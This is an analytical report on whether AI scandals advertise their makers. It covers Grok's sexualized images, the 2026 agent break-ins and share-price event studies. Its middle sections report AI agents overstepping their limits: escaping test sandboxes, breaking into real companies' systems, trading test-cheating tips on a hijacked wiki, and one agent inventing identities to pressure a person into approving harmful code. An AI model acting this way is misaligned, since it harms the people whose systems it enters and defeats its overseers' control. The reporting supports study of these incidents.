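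The reporters obtained a copy of the waiver and verified the companions' instructions, so the evidence for those is stronger than the rest. Many of the sources were anonymous, former employees may have grievances, and the 90 percent figure is one person's estimate. X, xAI and Musk did not answer the newspaper's detailed questions, so they have not disputed particular points.

Some later coverage went further than the evidence. Knobloch wrote that xAI might have generated the images intentionally to make X more interesting. The former employees say the company loosened its rules to attract users, but none of them describes a plan to provoke public outrage.

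### Did anyone arrange it?

The company's public statements during the scandal mostly bear on whether it benefited. On 6 January, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced record engagement without explaining the cause. Similarweb estimated that X had 125 million daily users on phones the next day, while its rival Threads had 141.5 million, according to 9to5Mac's *Threads more popular than X on iPhone; Grok CSAM controversy intensifies* (2026). X could still have had record engagement, because engagement measures how much people do on a network rather than how many people use it. Bier's post is weak evidence that X benefited from the images, because that week's news from Venezuela could have produced the same record. The post doesn't show that anyone had expected or arranged the scandal.

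When Musk boasted about Grok's place in the download charts, he praised its "up-to-the-second information". That is a different explanation for its success, and it also fits a week of dramatic news. As criticism grew, he wrote that heavy use was slowing Grok down and that the company was adding computers.

Musk also said that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok had made about 23,000 sexualized images that appeared to show children, based on 101 that it found in a sample of 20,000. Both statements could be true, because an image can be sexualized without nudity, but Musk's answer did not address most of the complaint.

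French prosecutors have made the most serious accusation. In March 2026 the Paris prosecutor's office told American authorities that the controversy "may have been deliberately orchestrated" to raise the value of X and xAI before the stock-market listing planned for June, according to Fortune (2026). They suspected Musk of encouraging it, according to Free Malaysia Today's *French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged deepfakes row to inflate X value* (2026). Musk had called the French search of X's offices a "political attack".

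This is the only outright allegation here that somebody arranged the scandal, and so far it is a suspicion. The planned listing gives Musk a possible motive, but he would have wanted Grok to grow anyway. His picture of himself in a bikini is consistent with the accusation, but equally consistent with his enjoying a popular new feature and not caring enough about how others were using it.

The nine days between that post and the first restrictions matter most, because by then the company could see what users were doing and could have switched the button off. Managers' messages from those days might show whether they left it on to attract attention, to keep usage high, or because nobody took charge.

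## Did the agent break-ins of 2026 advertise the companies that disclosed them?

Unlike Grok's image scandal, the agent break-ins involved no new feature that the public could try, and most people who read about them already knew about the companies' chatbots. If the news increased sales, it must have done so by changing what people thought of the models.

### The danger-as-capability argument

According to the danger-as-capability argument, reports that an AI system is dangerous persuade buyers and investors that it is powerful. A model can't do serious harm unless it is good at something, and the skills that help it break into a computer, such as planning and persistence, are also useful for office work. Buyers who hear that a model is dangerous may therefore expect better work from it and pay more for it.

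The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that buyers want skill above all. A break-in suggests that a model can do difficult things, but also that its maker can't keep it within its instructions. A security firm that attacks its clients' networks to test them may be impressed, but a bank that wants an agent to handle payments has more reason to be alarmed.

Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating a model's danger to get attention in 2019, before ChatGPT existed. That February, the company had announced GPT-2, a program that wrote passable paragraphs of English, and declined to release the full version because people might use it for spam or fake news. It released the full model in November, writing that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had no commercial product at the time, so the publicity could have helped its reputation but not its sales.

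Anthropic did something similar in April 2026 with Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Anthropic considered it too dangerous for the general public. It instead offered the model to a group of organizations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, to find and fix flaws in their own systems, and gave them $100 million in usage credits.

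Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "clearly incredible marketing". He compared it to telling people you were about to drop a bomb on them and then selling them a bomb shelter for $100 million, according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). Altman was talking about a competitor, and his comparison leaves out that Anthropic was giving the credits away. A company that holds back its best model also gives up sales. Still, free credits are a common way to win customers, and a large company that builds its security work around a model may later pay for it.

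Both companies had reported escapes before the summer, but in neither case had the model broken into another company. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic in April described an early version of Mythos that had broken out of a closed test environment, as its testers had instructed, and emailed a researcher about it. In May OpenAI reported that an internal model had got around its restrictions to post test results on a public website instead of the company's internal chat.

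### Four months of disclosures

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) admitted that its models were responsible. The models had searched Hugging Face's servers for the answers to their hacking test.

The admission led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, about one in 23,500, Claude had gained access to real organizations' systems. Those six runs made up the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. In the most serious incident, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. The rate is a poor guide to how often Claude would attack a real target within its reach, because Anthropic did not say how many of the runs had a working connection.

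On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported finding 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs of its own tests, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In one case, Mythos 5 invented online identities and pressed a real person to approve harmful code for a software project, but the person refused. Unlike Anthropic, the institute had given the models internet access on purpose.

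Meta followed on Wednesday, 5 August, when it confirmed a break-in that The Information, a technology news site, had uncovered. It launched Muse Code, its first coding agent, the same day. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, dates the news to the day after the launch. But soon after midnight on 6 August, Willison (2026) quoted a CNN report that Meta had confirmed the break-in on Wednesday.

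In early September Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a largely dormant German programming wiki and used it for roughly two months to trade tips on cheating in tests. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) described how the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. Two days later, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) listed other sites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher.

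The remaining disclosures came within six weeks. Anthropic added its fourth incident on 9 September. On 17 September OpenAI published six more cases, its first under a new disclosure policy (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The next day the Wall Street Journal revealed Gemini's three break-ins in May (also published in The Straits Times, 2026, as *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*). OpenAI disclosed another four cases on 16 October, involving financial, medical and government data.

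Irregular, an Israeli company that tests AI models, ran the tests in which Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models reached the internet. CybersecAsia's *Not one but three frontier AI firms saw models escape test sandboxes* (2026) also traces the Hugging Face break-in to Irregular, but that conflicts with OpenAI's account of an internal test on its own infrastructure.

### The case that it was marketing

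Several people in the security industry doubted that the companies were disclosing the incidents just to be open. Ilia Kolochenko, chief executive of the security firm ImmuniWeb, thought at least some of the incidents were "part of a well-orchestrated marketing campaign" (Page, 2026, *Meta latest to tell world its AI agent wandered out*). In his view, the companies had sealed their test environments so badly that the models had not broken out of anything. Alex Goller, of the security firm Illumio, thought the timing of Meta's disclosure meant it was either a stunt or a sign of inattention.

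Snehal Antani, who runs the security firm Horizon3.ai, complained that the labs' "fear-mongering" was making experts roll their eyes. He told Axios for *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* that his team had seen similar breakouts in 2019. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* said it was "tough not to be cynical" about Anthropic's post. Constellation analyst Chirag Mehta paraphrased the post's message as "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3."

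OpenAI's wording supports the accusation better than any of these remarks. Its July post described "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". It included a chart comparing models' performance in long simulated attacks, which is unusual in an apology. It also encouraged security teams to apply for access to OpenAI's models, three months after Altman had mocked Anthropic for its bomb shelter. Konstantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London said that revealing such abilities in an unreleased model "conveniently serves as an ad for it".

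OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. In June, before any of the break-ins were known, The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) had suggested that both companies were warning about AI with investors in mind.

Others suspect that the companies wanted regulation more than sales. Hussain (2026) writes in *Who's afraid of 'rogue AI'?* that the order of events suggests a "well-orchestrated PR campaign". The article cites a New York Post investigation, based on industry insiders, that accused OpenAI and Anthropic of exaggerating the incidents to win rules that would keep out future competitors. It also quotes Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissing "doomsday narratives" as theatrics.

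In its strongest form, the accusation is that the companies run tests likely to produce alarming behavior, with safeguards off and too little monitoring. When something goes wrong, they allegedly describe it in terms that make the models sound brilliant, just as investors are deciding what the companies are worth. None of this requires anyone to have staged a break-in. On this view, the descriptions aren't intended for security experts, who may dismiss them.

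### Can a sincere warning still sell?

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that a company can mean what it says about danger and still profit from saying it. He discusses Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September. Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

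Serazio answers that it can be both. He argues that companies valued so highly need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could wipe out civilization. Such a technology, he suggests, would also seem capable of routine office work. In his view, the warnings help sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to.

Serazio has also studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes including efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. This is slightly awkward for his argument, because when companies pay for advertising, they seem to promise convenience. He could reply that commercials are aimed at consumers, while talk of extinction impresses investors.

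The blogger Scott Alexander takes the other side in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), rejecting three theories about the companies' warnings: that they are meant to hype the product, distract from present harms, or get competitors banned. He argues that AI experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Some employees have also given up a great deal of money to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticize the company.

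Alexander also shows that the companies' leaders had these fears before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2013, Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, was already debating how to keep superintelligence from destroying humanity, and he did not work in technology at the time. Finally, Alexander thinks such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

The survey and Amodei's history are good evidence that the warnings are sincere. They don't refute Serazio, whose claim is about how a warning affects listeners, whatever the speaker believes. If warnings of danger do help sell a product, they should help more when independent experts agree with them.

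Alexander's account also describes sincerity and salesmanship in the same company. In 2017, Amodei, then at OpenAI, hired an adviser who proposed a coalition of labs to avoid an AI arms race. The adviser later told the New Yorker that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. Different people at OpenAI wanted different things, so it may be a mistake to ask whether the company as a whole sincerely feared its technology.

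More importantly, Alexander is defending warnings about what might happen, and the break-ins had already happened. Amodei's worries in 2013 can't explain why Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July 2026, or why it described them as it did. For an incident, better evidence comes from who revealed it, how long that took, how the company described it and what it gave up afterward.

### Who made each case public?

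One would expect a company with a publicity campaign to announce its own news. The table shows how often that happened.

| Case | Who made it public first | Time since the event |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Hugging Face | less than a week |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | Anthropic | up to about three months |
| Meta | The Information | — |
| OpenAI, German wiki | Reuters | at least two months |
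| Anthropic, fourth incident | Anthropic | about eight months |
| Google | The Wall Street Journal | about four months |
| OpenAI, October cases | OpenAI | months, for the two it rated "critical" |

OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, only a day after it connected its models to the intrusion. But Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and was investigating it, so OpenAI probably couldn't have kept its role secret for long. OpenAI had also missed earlier signs. According to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May an internal team had noticed agents passing messages and reaching the internet without permission. The managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what that meant.

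Hugging Face's role counts against the theory that OpenAI and Anthropic planned the sequence to win strict rules. Hugging Face hosts open AI models, and rules that only giant companies could afford would hurt its business. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, is quoted in OpenAI's post calling for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", so it seems unlikely that he would have joined a campaign to restrict access.

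A simpler explanation for why so many disclosures came so close together is that one led to others. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's admission and found that Irregular's tests had been connected to the internet by mistake. Irregular had other clients, and its spokesperson described Meta's case as the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier, according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s AI Goes Rogue and Hacks Another Company* (2026). Once one client had found the fault, the others had good reason to look for it, and reporters had good reason to ask about it.

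OpenAI's conduct over the German wiki looks the least like a planned campaign. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the agents for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which doesn't rule out pressure from executives. The Nightingale researchers noticed that the agents had stopped abruptly after someone visited the wiki from addresses tied to OpenAI. Representative Pat Ryan said that OpenAI had refused to answer when he and a colleague asked about similar cases. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report on the wiki, but did not say when.

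Hugging Face decided when the impressive break-in became public, and OpenAI chose only how to describe its own part. A cynic's claim that OpenAI advertised that break-in and hid the embarrassing one therefore overstates OpenAI's control, though it fits the record better than a campaign planned from the start. OpenAI would have had a motive, because agents that defeat a well-known AI company's security look powerful, while agents that fill a hobby site with cheating tips look like vandals.

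OpenAI did publish ten more cases in September and October, but it had promised a disclosure policy only after the criticism over the wiki, and it was slow even then. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company did not discover or disclose two critical incidents until months after they happened.

Gemini broke into three companies in May, but Google still hadn't announced it on 6 August, when Willison joked that Gemini needed to catch up on "accidentally cyberattacking other companies". In the headline of *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), TechSpot accuses Google of keeping quiet for months. It isn't clear when Google's managers found out. But if they knew by August, they evidently didn't expect the news to help sell Gemini, even after seeing three rivals get a great deal of attention for similar incidents.

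The accusation fits Anthropic best, since it went looking for incidents that the victims it reached had not noticed, and then announced them itself. But it had told those victims and Irregular on 27 July, three days before it published, and after that it could no longer be sure of keeping the matter private.

### Boasting and playing down

If the companies wanted to profit from their models seeming dangerous, they would probably have stressed how powerful those models were. OpenAI did so at first. Its July post attributed the break-in partly to an "even more capable pre-release model", which sounds like an upcoming product. A week later OpenAI added that this model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. No model due for release had taken part, so readers impressed by the first version had no new product to wait for.

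OpenAI also drew complaints for publishing too little. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, asked for far more detail "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it". OpenAI released a full technical report five weeks after its admission, and by then it was calling the incident a "warning shot". That phrase can be both a warning and a boast, much as Serazio describes.

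Anthropic's July post took almost the opposite approach and, if it was an advertisement, promoted caution. The company stressed that Claude had used only basic techniques and had not found any complex flaws. It called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a problem with the model's values, and pointed out that its newest model had stopped after identifying its target as real. The Constellation analysts took this as a hint to buy the latest model, although that model was for internal research and not for sale.

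Six weeks later, Anthropic retracted much of this. It admitted that it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs, and that on closer review the models had explained away evidence that the internet was real. It said the research model's decision to stop "may have been a lucky outcome". When researchers restarted the model from earlier points in the same run, it usually continued the attack.

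Anthropic also simulated its worst case, in which Mythos 5 had uploaded a harmful program to a public software library. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of the trials, and two newer Claude models behaved similarly in about 30 percent. The improvement could help Anthropic sell the newer models, but few advertisers would choose to publish a failure rate of 30 percent.

Meta and Google played their cases down, and their explanations don't make the models sound especially powerful. Meta blamed Irregular for mistakenly connecting Meta's model to the internet. A Google security executive said Gemini had treated the websites as part of its test. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Gemini took no information.

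Outside experts mostly blamed carelessness too. Those who spoke to Axios for *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) pointed to preventable weaknesses in the test environments. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American, "You just don't test without monitoring." Goller offered two explanations, a stunt or inattention, and the evidence for inattention is much stronger.

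Kolochenko's criticism partly undermines itself. If the models got out only because security was lax, the break-ins are evidence of sloppy companies rather than brilliant models, and sloppiness is hard to sell. His accusation holds only if the public misses this point, though many people may well have missed it. It is also more plausible for OpenAI, whose models found an unknown flaw to get out, than for Anthropic or Meta.

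### What the companies gave up

An incident that brings publicity is less beneficial to a company if it also delays the company's work. OpenAI withdrew the research model mainly responsible for the break-in and delayed its most advanced training runs. It also accepted stricter controls that it expected to slow its research.

OpenAI's best-known sacrifice, the slower release of its next model, Astra, doesn't really belong on this list. OpenAI announced the slowdown on 7 August because, according to Axios, tests had found "critical" hacking abilities in Astra itself, though many readers must have connected it with Hugging Face. This raises the same question as GPT-2, because a company that delays a model for being too capable also tells everyone how capable it is. The delay was short, as OpenAI was already rolling Astra out by 7 September.

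Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also stopped its riskier training exercises for several weeks, and some had not resumed by the end of August. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring, but it did not yet know of any break-in, so that move was not a consequence of the incidents.

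The two companies also gave outsiders different amounts of access. Anthropic agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigate for at least eight weeks and question employees about confidential matters. OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, but let them examine only about a week of events and spend only a few days in its offices. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford compared this to investigating a plane crash after someone had destroyed the wreckage. OpenAI's limits look more like an attempt to contain the story than to publicize it.

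These effects are hard to value in money. Losing a few weeks of some kinds of training matters in a close race, but a company might accept that for enough good publicity. The admissions also brought legal risk, which companies would not normally take on for marketing. Within weeks, 15 Republican state attorneys general had told OpenAI that it may have broken the law, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

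### What did customers do?

Business customers were the most likely to care about the break-ins, because the companies were selling them agents to work unsupervised. Patrick Moorhead, an analyst who follows business technology, told Fortune that trust in the leading models "has been eroded" and that their makers would lose business as a result. He was certain that companies now gave security more weight when choosing a supplier. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety research group Apollo Research, had told Scientific American that the labs have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to prevent this behavior and still can't.

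Both men know the industry well, but Moorhead was making a forecast two weeks after OpenAI's admission, and he gave no figures. A customer can give security more weight and still buy from OpenAI, especially if every large rival has had a break-in too. By late September, a buyer who wanted to avoid all four companies would have had to give up most of the best-known American models.

Neither Moorhead's remarks nor the companies' own posts isolate an effect on users or revenue. Total sales for the second half of 2026 would not either, because new products could also have affected them. Meta launched Muse Code on the day its break-in became public, OpenAI was rolling out Astra within seven weeks of its admission, and Anthropic had at least two models newer than Mythos 5 by early September.

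Google may provide a better comparison. From early August to mid-September, the public knew about break-ins by OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Meta's models but not about Google's. If danger attracts buyers, new business customers should have favored those three companies in that period, and Google's share should have partly recovered after 18 September. If danger deters buyers, the reverse should have happened. Weekly counts of new business accounts could test this, if adjusted for the launches.

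OpenAI gained at least one user directly from the break-in. It added Hugging Face to the program that gives security teams special access to its models, and helped Hugging Face use them to improve its defenses. When OpenAI got in touch, Hugging Face had already stopped the intruders and was investigating them with open-source models.

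## How do investors react when an AI system misbehaves?

When news about a company comes out, investors revise their forecasts of its earnings within hours. Share prices therefore reflect the expected effects of new users, lost customers, fines and rivals' gains together, which customer counts do not. If viral misbehavior were good marketing, the company's shares should rise. This test works for Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, which are publicly traded, but not for xAI, OpenAI or Anthropic, which were private when their scandals broke.

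### How an event study works

A share that falls 5 percent on the day of a scandal might have fallen 3 percent anyway, because the whole market was falling. An event study estimates what the share would have done without the news and subtracts it. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), a technical manual, gives the usual formula:

abnormal return = share's return − (alpha + beta × market's return)

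The part in parentheses is the expected return. Beta measures how much the share usually moves when the market moves. With a beta of 1.15, a 1 percent fall in the market normally goes with a 1.15 percent fall in the share. Alpha is the share's average daily return when the market doesn't move, and is normally close to zero. The analyst estimates both from about a year of daily returns, stopping two days before the event so that the news can't distort them.

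Investors may hear the news early or take time to react, so the analyst adds up the abnormal returns over a few days. If there are many events, the analyst averages these sums and tests whether the average is larger than chance would produce, given how much shares fluctuate in ordinary weeks. The manual also recommends capping extreme values so that one collapse can't dominate the average.

### Alphabet after Bard's error

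Google introduced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft introduced the new Bing. On 8 February, Reuters pointed out that Bard, in an advertisement, had wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. A European telescope had taken that picture in 2004. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 7.68 percent that day, from $107.64 to $99.37, according to IOL's *Google's parent company loses more than $100 billion over wrong AI chatbot answer* (2023).

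The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 1.11 percent on the same day, according to Kitco's *Wall St falls after recent strong gains, Alphabet shares sink* (2023). It fell another 0.88 percent on Thursday, which Mandl (2023), in *US STOCKS-Wall St dips as Treasury yields rise after auction*, put down mainly to rising interest rates on government bonds. An analysis of Alphabet from the University of Iowa (2023) gives its beta as 1.15. With alpha set to zero, the calculation looks like this:

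| | 8 February | 9 February | Two-day sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet's return | −7.68% | −4.39% | −12.07% |
| S&P 500's return | −1.11% | −0.88% | −1.99% |
| Expected return (1.15 × S&P 500) | −1.28% | −1.01% | −2.29% |
| Abnormal return | −6.40% | −3.38% | −9.78% |

The market therefore explains only about a fifth of the fall. Alphabet's return for Thursday comes from a poor source, a garbled repost titled *What's Behind Alphabet Stock's New Drop Today?* (2023), but it is consistent with the drop of as much as 5.1 percent during the day that Bloomberg's *Alphabet's $100 Billion Stock Swoon Shows AI Stakes Are Rising* (2023) reports. The beta dates from April, so the data behind it probably include the Bard days. This hardly affects the result, because any beta between 1.0 and 1.3 puts Wednesday's abnormal return between −6.6 and −6.2 percent.

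The cause of the abnormal return is much harder to identify, because an event study measures the effect of everything investors learned about the company in those two days. The EastAfrican's *Alphabet shares dive after Google's chatbot gives incorrect answer* (2023) reports that a company event on the same Wednesday "failed to dazzle", and that investors feared Google was losing ground to Microsoft. Bloomberg noted that Alphabet had fallen only 2.8 percent after missing its earnings estimates. If a wrong answer about a telescope lowered the share price more than disappointing profits did, investors must have taken it as a sign of something larger, probably that Google might lose its hold on search.

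The loss did not last. In early February, Alphabet's shares were up 18.8 percent for the year. By mid-September they were up 55.7 percent, according to the University of Maryland's *2023 Percentage Returns to 5 Largest Stocks* (2023). Someone who bought just before the Bard launch and held until then would have gained about 31 percent (1.557 ÷ 1.188), compared with about 8 percent from the S&P 500. Seven months of other news contributed to that recovery, so it doesn't prove that investors had overreacted in February.

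### Microsoft in the week of Sydney

Bard had only made a factual mistake, but a week later Microsoft's chatbot was threatening its users. The weekly returns below come from year-to-date figures in the University of Maryland's *2023 YTD percentage Returns of 5 Largest U.S. Stocks* (2023) and the same blog's posts of 11 February, 18 February and 25 February. The last two columns subtract the index's return, which assumes a beta of 1.

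| Week ending | Microsoft | Alphabet | S&P 500 | Microsoft minus index | Alphabet minus index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February (launches of Bard and Bing) | +1.9% | −9.8% | −1.1% | +3.0 | −8.7 |
| 17 February (Sydney makes headlines) | −1.9% | −0.3% | −0.3% | −1.6 | 0.0 |
| 24 February (Bing comes to phones) | −3.4% | −5.5% | −2.6% | −0.8 | −2.9 |

Microsoft's shares lagged the market by 1.6 percentage points in the week of the worst coverage. Individual stocks often differ that much from the index in an ordinary week, and some investors may just have been taking profits after the excitement of the launch. Over all three weeks, Microsoft's shares fell 3.5 percent, slightly less than the index's 4.0 percent.

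Investors did not reward Microsoft for Sydney's fame, since its stock gained on the market only in the launch week, mostly before the hostile conversations spread. They didn't punish it much either. The comparison with Alphabet suggests that they cared more about which company was ahead in AI than about which chatbot behaved better. Sydney was rude, but it was more advanced than what Google had shown.

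### Alphabet and the Gemini images

Alphabet had a more typical scandal a year later, when users of Gemini, Bard's successor, found that it produced inaccurate historical pictures, sometimes replacing white people with people of other races. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on 22 February 2024. Over the following days, Alphabet's shares fell 5.4 percent, a loss of $96.9 billion in market value, while the S&P 500 fell 0.3 percent, according to Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout as CEO does damage control*. Alphabet's abnormal return was therefore about −5.1 percent.

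Most of the decline came on Monday, 26 February, when the shares fell 4.5 percent to $138.75, their second-steepest daily loss in a year, according to Greek Reporter (2024). The result of an event study therefore depends heavily on the choice of dates. An analyst who took the Thursday as the event and included one trading day on either side would have stopped on the Friday and missed nearly all of the decline. But choosing the Monday because the shares fell that day would mean assuming that the scandal caused the fall.

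Alphabet's shares recovered again. They ended 2024 at $190.44, up 35.6 percent for the year, according to Macrotrends' *Alphabet Inc* (2025). That was about 37 percent above their closing price on 26 February.

Alphabet's shares have also fallen after a product delay. An undated CME Group market summary lists the company as a notable decliner on a day when it had postponed a new version of Gemini. Technology shares were falling generally that day, so the delay may explain only part of the drop. But if investors punish delays as well as botched releases, managers have a reason to risk releasing early.

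Alphabet's two share price falls don't support the idea that misbehavior is good publicity, and Microsoft's shares barely moved. However, people remember Alphabet's falls largely because the losses were so big. An AI failure that didn't move the share price would not have produced a headline about $100 billion, so the losses in the famous cases are larger than usual.

### Studies of many failures

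In *Are companies better off with AI?*, Song, Deng and Wang (2024) partly avoided that problem by studying 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. They found that the failures lowered the companies' value on average. The losses were greater for small firms and in more recent years. Accuracy failures did the most damage, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness.

That ranking fits the contrast between Bard and Sydney, since Bard's failure was one of accuracy. The result for small firms counts against the idea that scandals help little-known companies. If bad publicity helped small firms the way bad reviews helped new novelists, small firms' shares should have suffered less than those of famous firms, or even risen. One possible explanation is that a single failure affects a larger part of a small company's business. Another is that many of the 120 failures got little attention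 outside the financial press. Such a failure gives investors bad news without bringing the company new customers, so the study is not a clean test of viral misbehavior.

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports an average short-term abnormal loss of 21.04 percent for five American financial companies. The financial industry as a whole lost 0.13 percent over three days.

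The 21 percent average is unreliable, partly because it covers only five companies, so one disaster could account for most of it. If one company lost 85 percent of its value and the other four lost 5 percent each, the average would be 21 percent, although no company had lost close to that amount. Durongkadej and colleagues also found that companies with AI incidents had lower cash flow and a higher risk of bankruptcy than those without. The incidents may have weakened them, but companies already in trouble may also have had more incidents, and their shares would have been more likely to fall sharply on any bad news. The average is also more than twice the percentage Alphabet lost over Bard, in one of the most publicized AI failures ever.

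### How a significant result can disappear

Research on cyberattacks has a longer history, and it gives reason for caution about Song and colleagues' larger sample too. For about twenty years, most event studies found that a cyberattack lowers the victim's share price. Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues tested this in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, using 167 incidents at 73 North American companies, which they filtered from more than 100,000 news headlines.

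Like other studies, the initial analysis found that share prices fell. In a subset of 126 incidents, the average abnormal return over three days was −0.84 percent. This loss was statistically significant. Its t-statistic, which is the average return divided by its standard error, was −2.58, and by convention a value beyond about 2 in either direction counts as significant.

But the usual calculation treats every incident as independent, even though many of the companies that suffer cyberattacks are technology firms whose shares rise and fall together for reasons that the market index doesn't capture. The average correlation between the 48 companies in the subset was only 0.012, but correcting for it multiplies the margin of error by √(1 + 47 × 0.012), or about 1.25, which alone shrinks the t-statistic to about −2.1.

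Shares also often fluctuate more around an incident than in a quiet period, with some victims' shares rising and others' falling sharply. The usual calculation assumes that they fluctuate equally in both. When Maréchal and colleagues allowed for the extra fluctuation too, the t-statistic shrank to −1.23. The average loss was still 0.84 percent, but chance could easily have produced it.

They then looked for types of incident that did lead to losses. Data breaches stood out, with an average loss of about 1.3 percent, or $1.9 billion. That is plausible, but they tested 11 types of incident, and one would be expected to pass their loosest test by luck. They also highlight a 5.2 percent loss in the health sector, although they do not mark it as statistically significant in their own table.

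Song and colleagues studied 120 AI failures, about as many as the 126 incidents in this subset, and their estimates may have the same problems if many of those failures struck similar companies in the same few years. Their finding that investors have grown harsher also calls for caution, because an earlier study of cyberattacks found that investors became more lenient after 2001, and Maréchal and colleagues found no trend over time. AI failures probably cost companies something on average, as one would expect and as the available estimates show, but the size of the loss is much less certain.

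The same caution applies to the break-ins of 2026. If investors see dangerous behavior as a sign of capability, Alphabet's abnormal return should have been positive on 18 September, when Gemini's break-ins became known. But even a large rise in its shares would be a single observation, and a handful of break-ins at similar companies within two months would provide little more evidence.

### Do investors charge for the risk?

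An event study examines a company after something has gone wrong, but investors might also demand compensation in advance for holding shares that AI trouble could hurt. Economists call a risk "priced" if shares exposed to it earn higher returns on average. Most company scandals should not be priced, because an investor who owns shares in hundreds of companies loses little when one of them falls. Only a risk that hits many companies at once is hard to avoid by diversifying.

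Shen's *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) tested that question with 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 that mentioned both AI and risk. Such articles grew from 0.31 percent of the newspaper's output to 7.70 percent over the decade. A program sorted them into recurring topics, and Shen matched 14 of these to a standard list of seven kinds of AI risk. Only four kinds appeared strongly enough to produce a daily news index: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm.

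Shen then measured how strongly each share moved with unexpected changes in each index. Only sensitivity to the misinformation index was reliably linked to returns. After allowing for other known influences, shares that rose most with that index earned about 0.5 percent a month more than those that rose least, or 6 or 7 percent a year.

The peaks in the index came mostly from policy news, such as the passage of the European Union's AI Act, American executive orders and companies' voluntary safety commitments. Shen concludes that investors were responding to how clear the rules for AI were. Despite its name, the index has little to do with misbehaving chatbots, so the result doesn't show a premium for companies whose chatbots tell lies.

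Toxic content and system failures are the kinds of risk closest to viral misbehavior, but neither produced an index, so Shen could not test whether investors react to them. The articles also stop in December 2025, before Grok's image scandal had grown and before the agent break-ins. Since then, AI failures have hit several companies in quick succession, a pattern that could make them a risk for the whole market.

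### What companies tell their shareholders

Companies that sell shares to the American public must describe their material risks in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A risk is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The filings are a rough guide to which kinds of AI misbehavior companies think could cost them money.

In *Whose Risks Count?* (November 2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues compared AI incidents with these filings. They found 1,901 incidents where a company involved had filed reports both before and after. They used AI models to label each incident and each warning with one of 24 types of risk, and checked samples by hand.

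| Had the company disclosed this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

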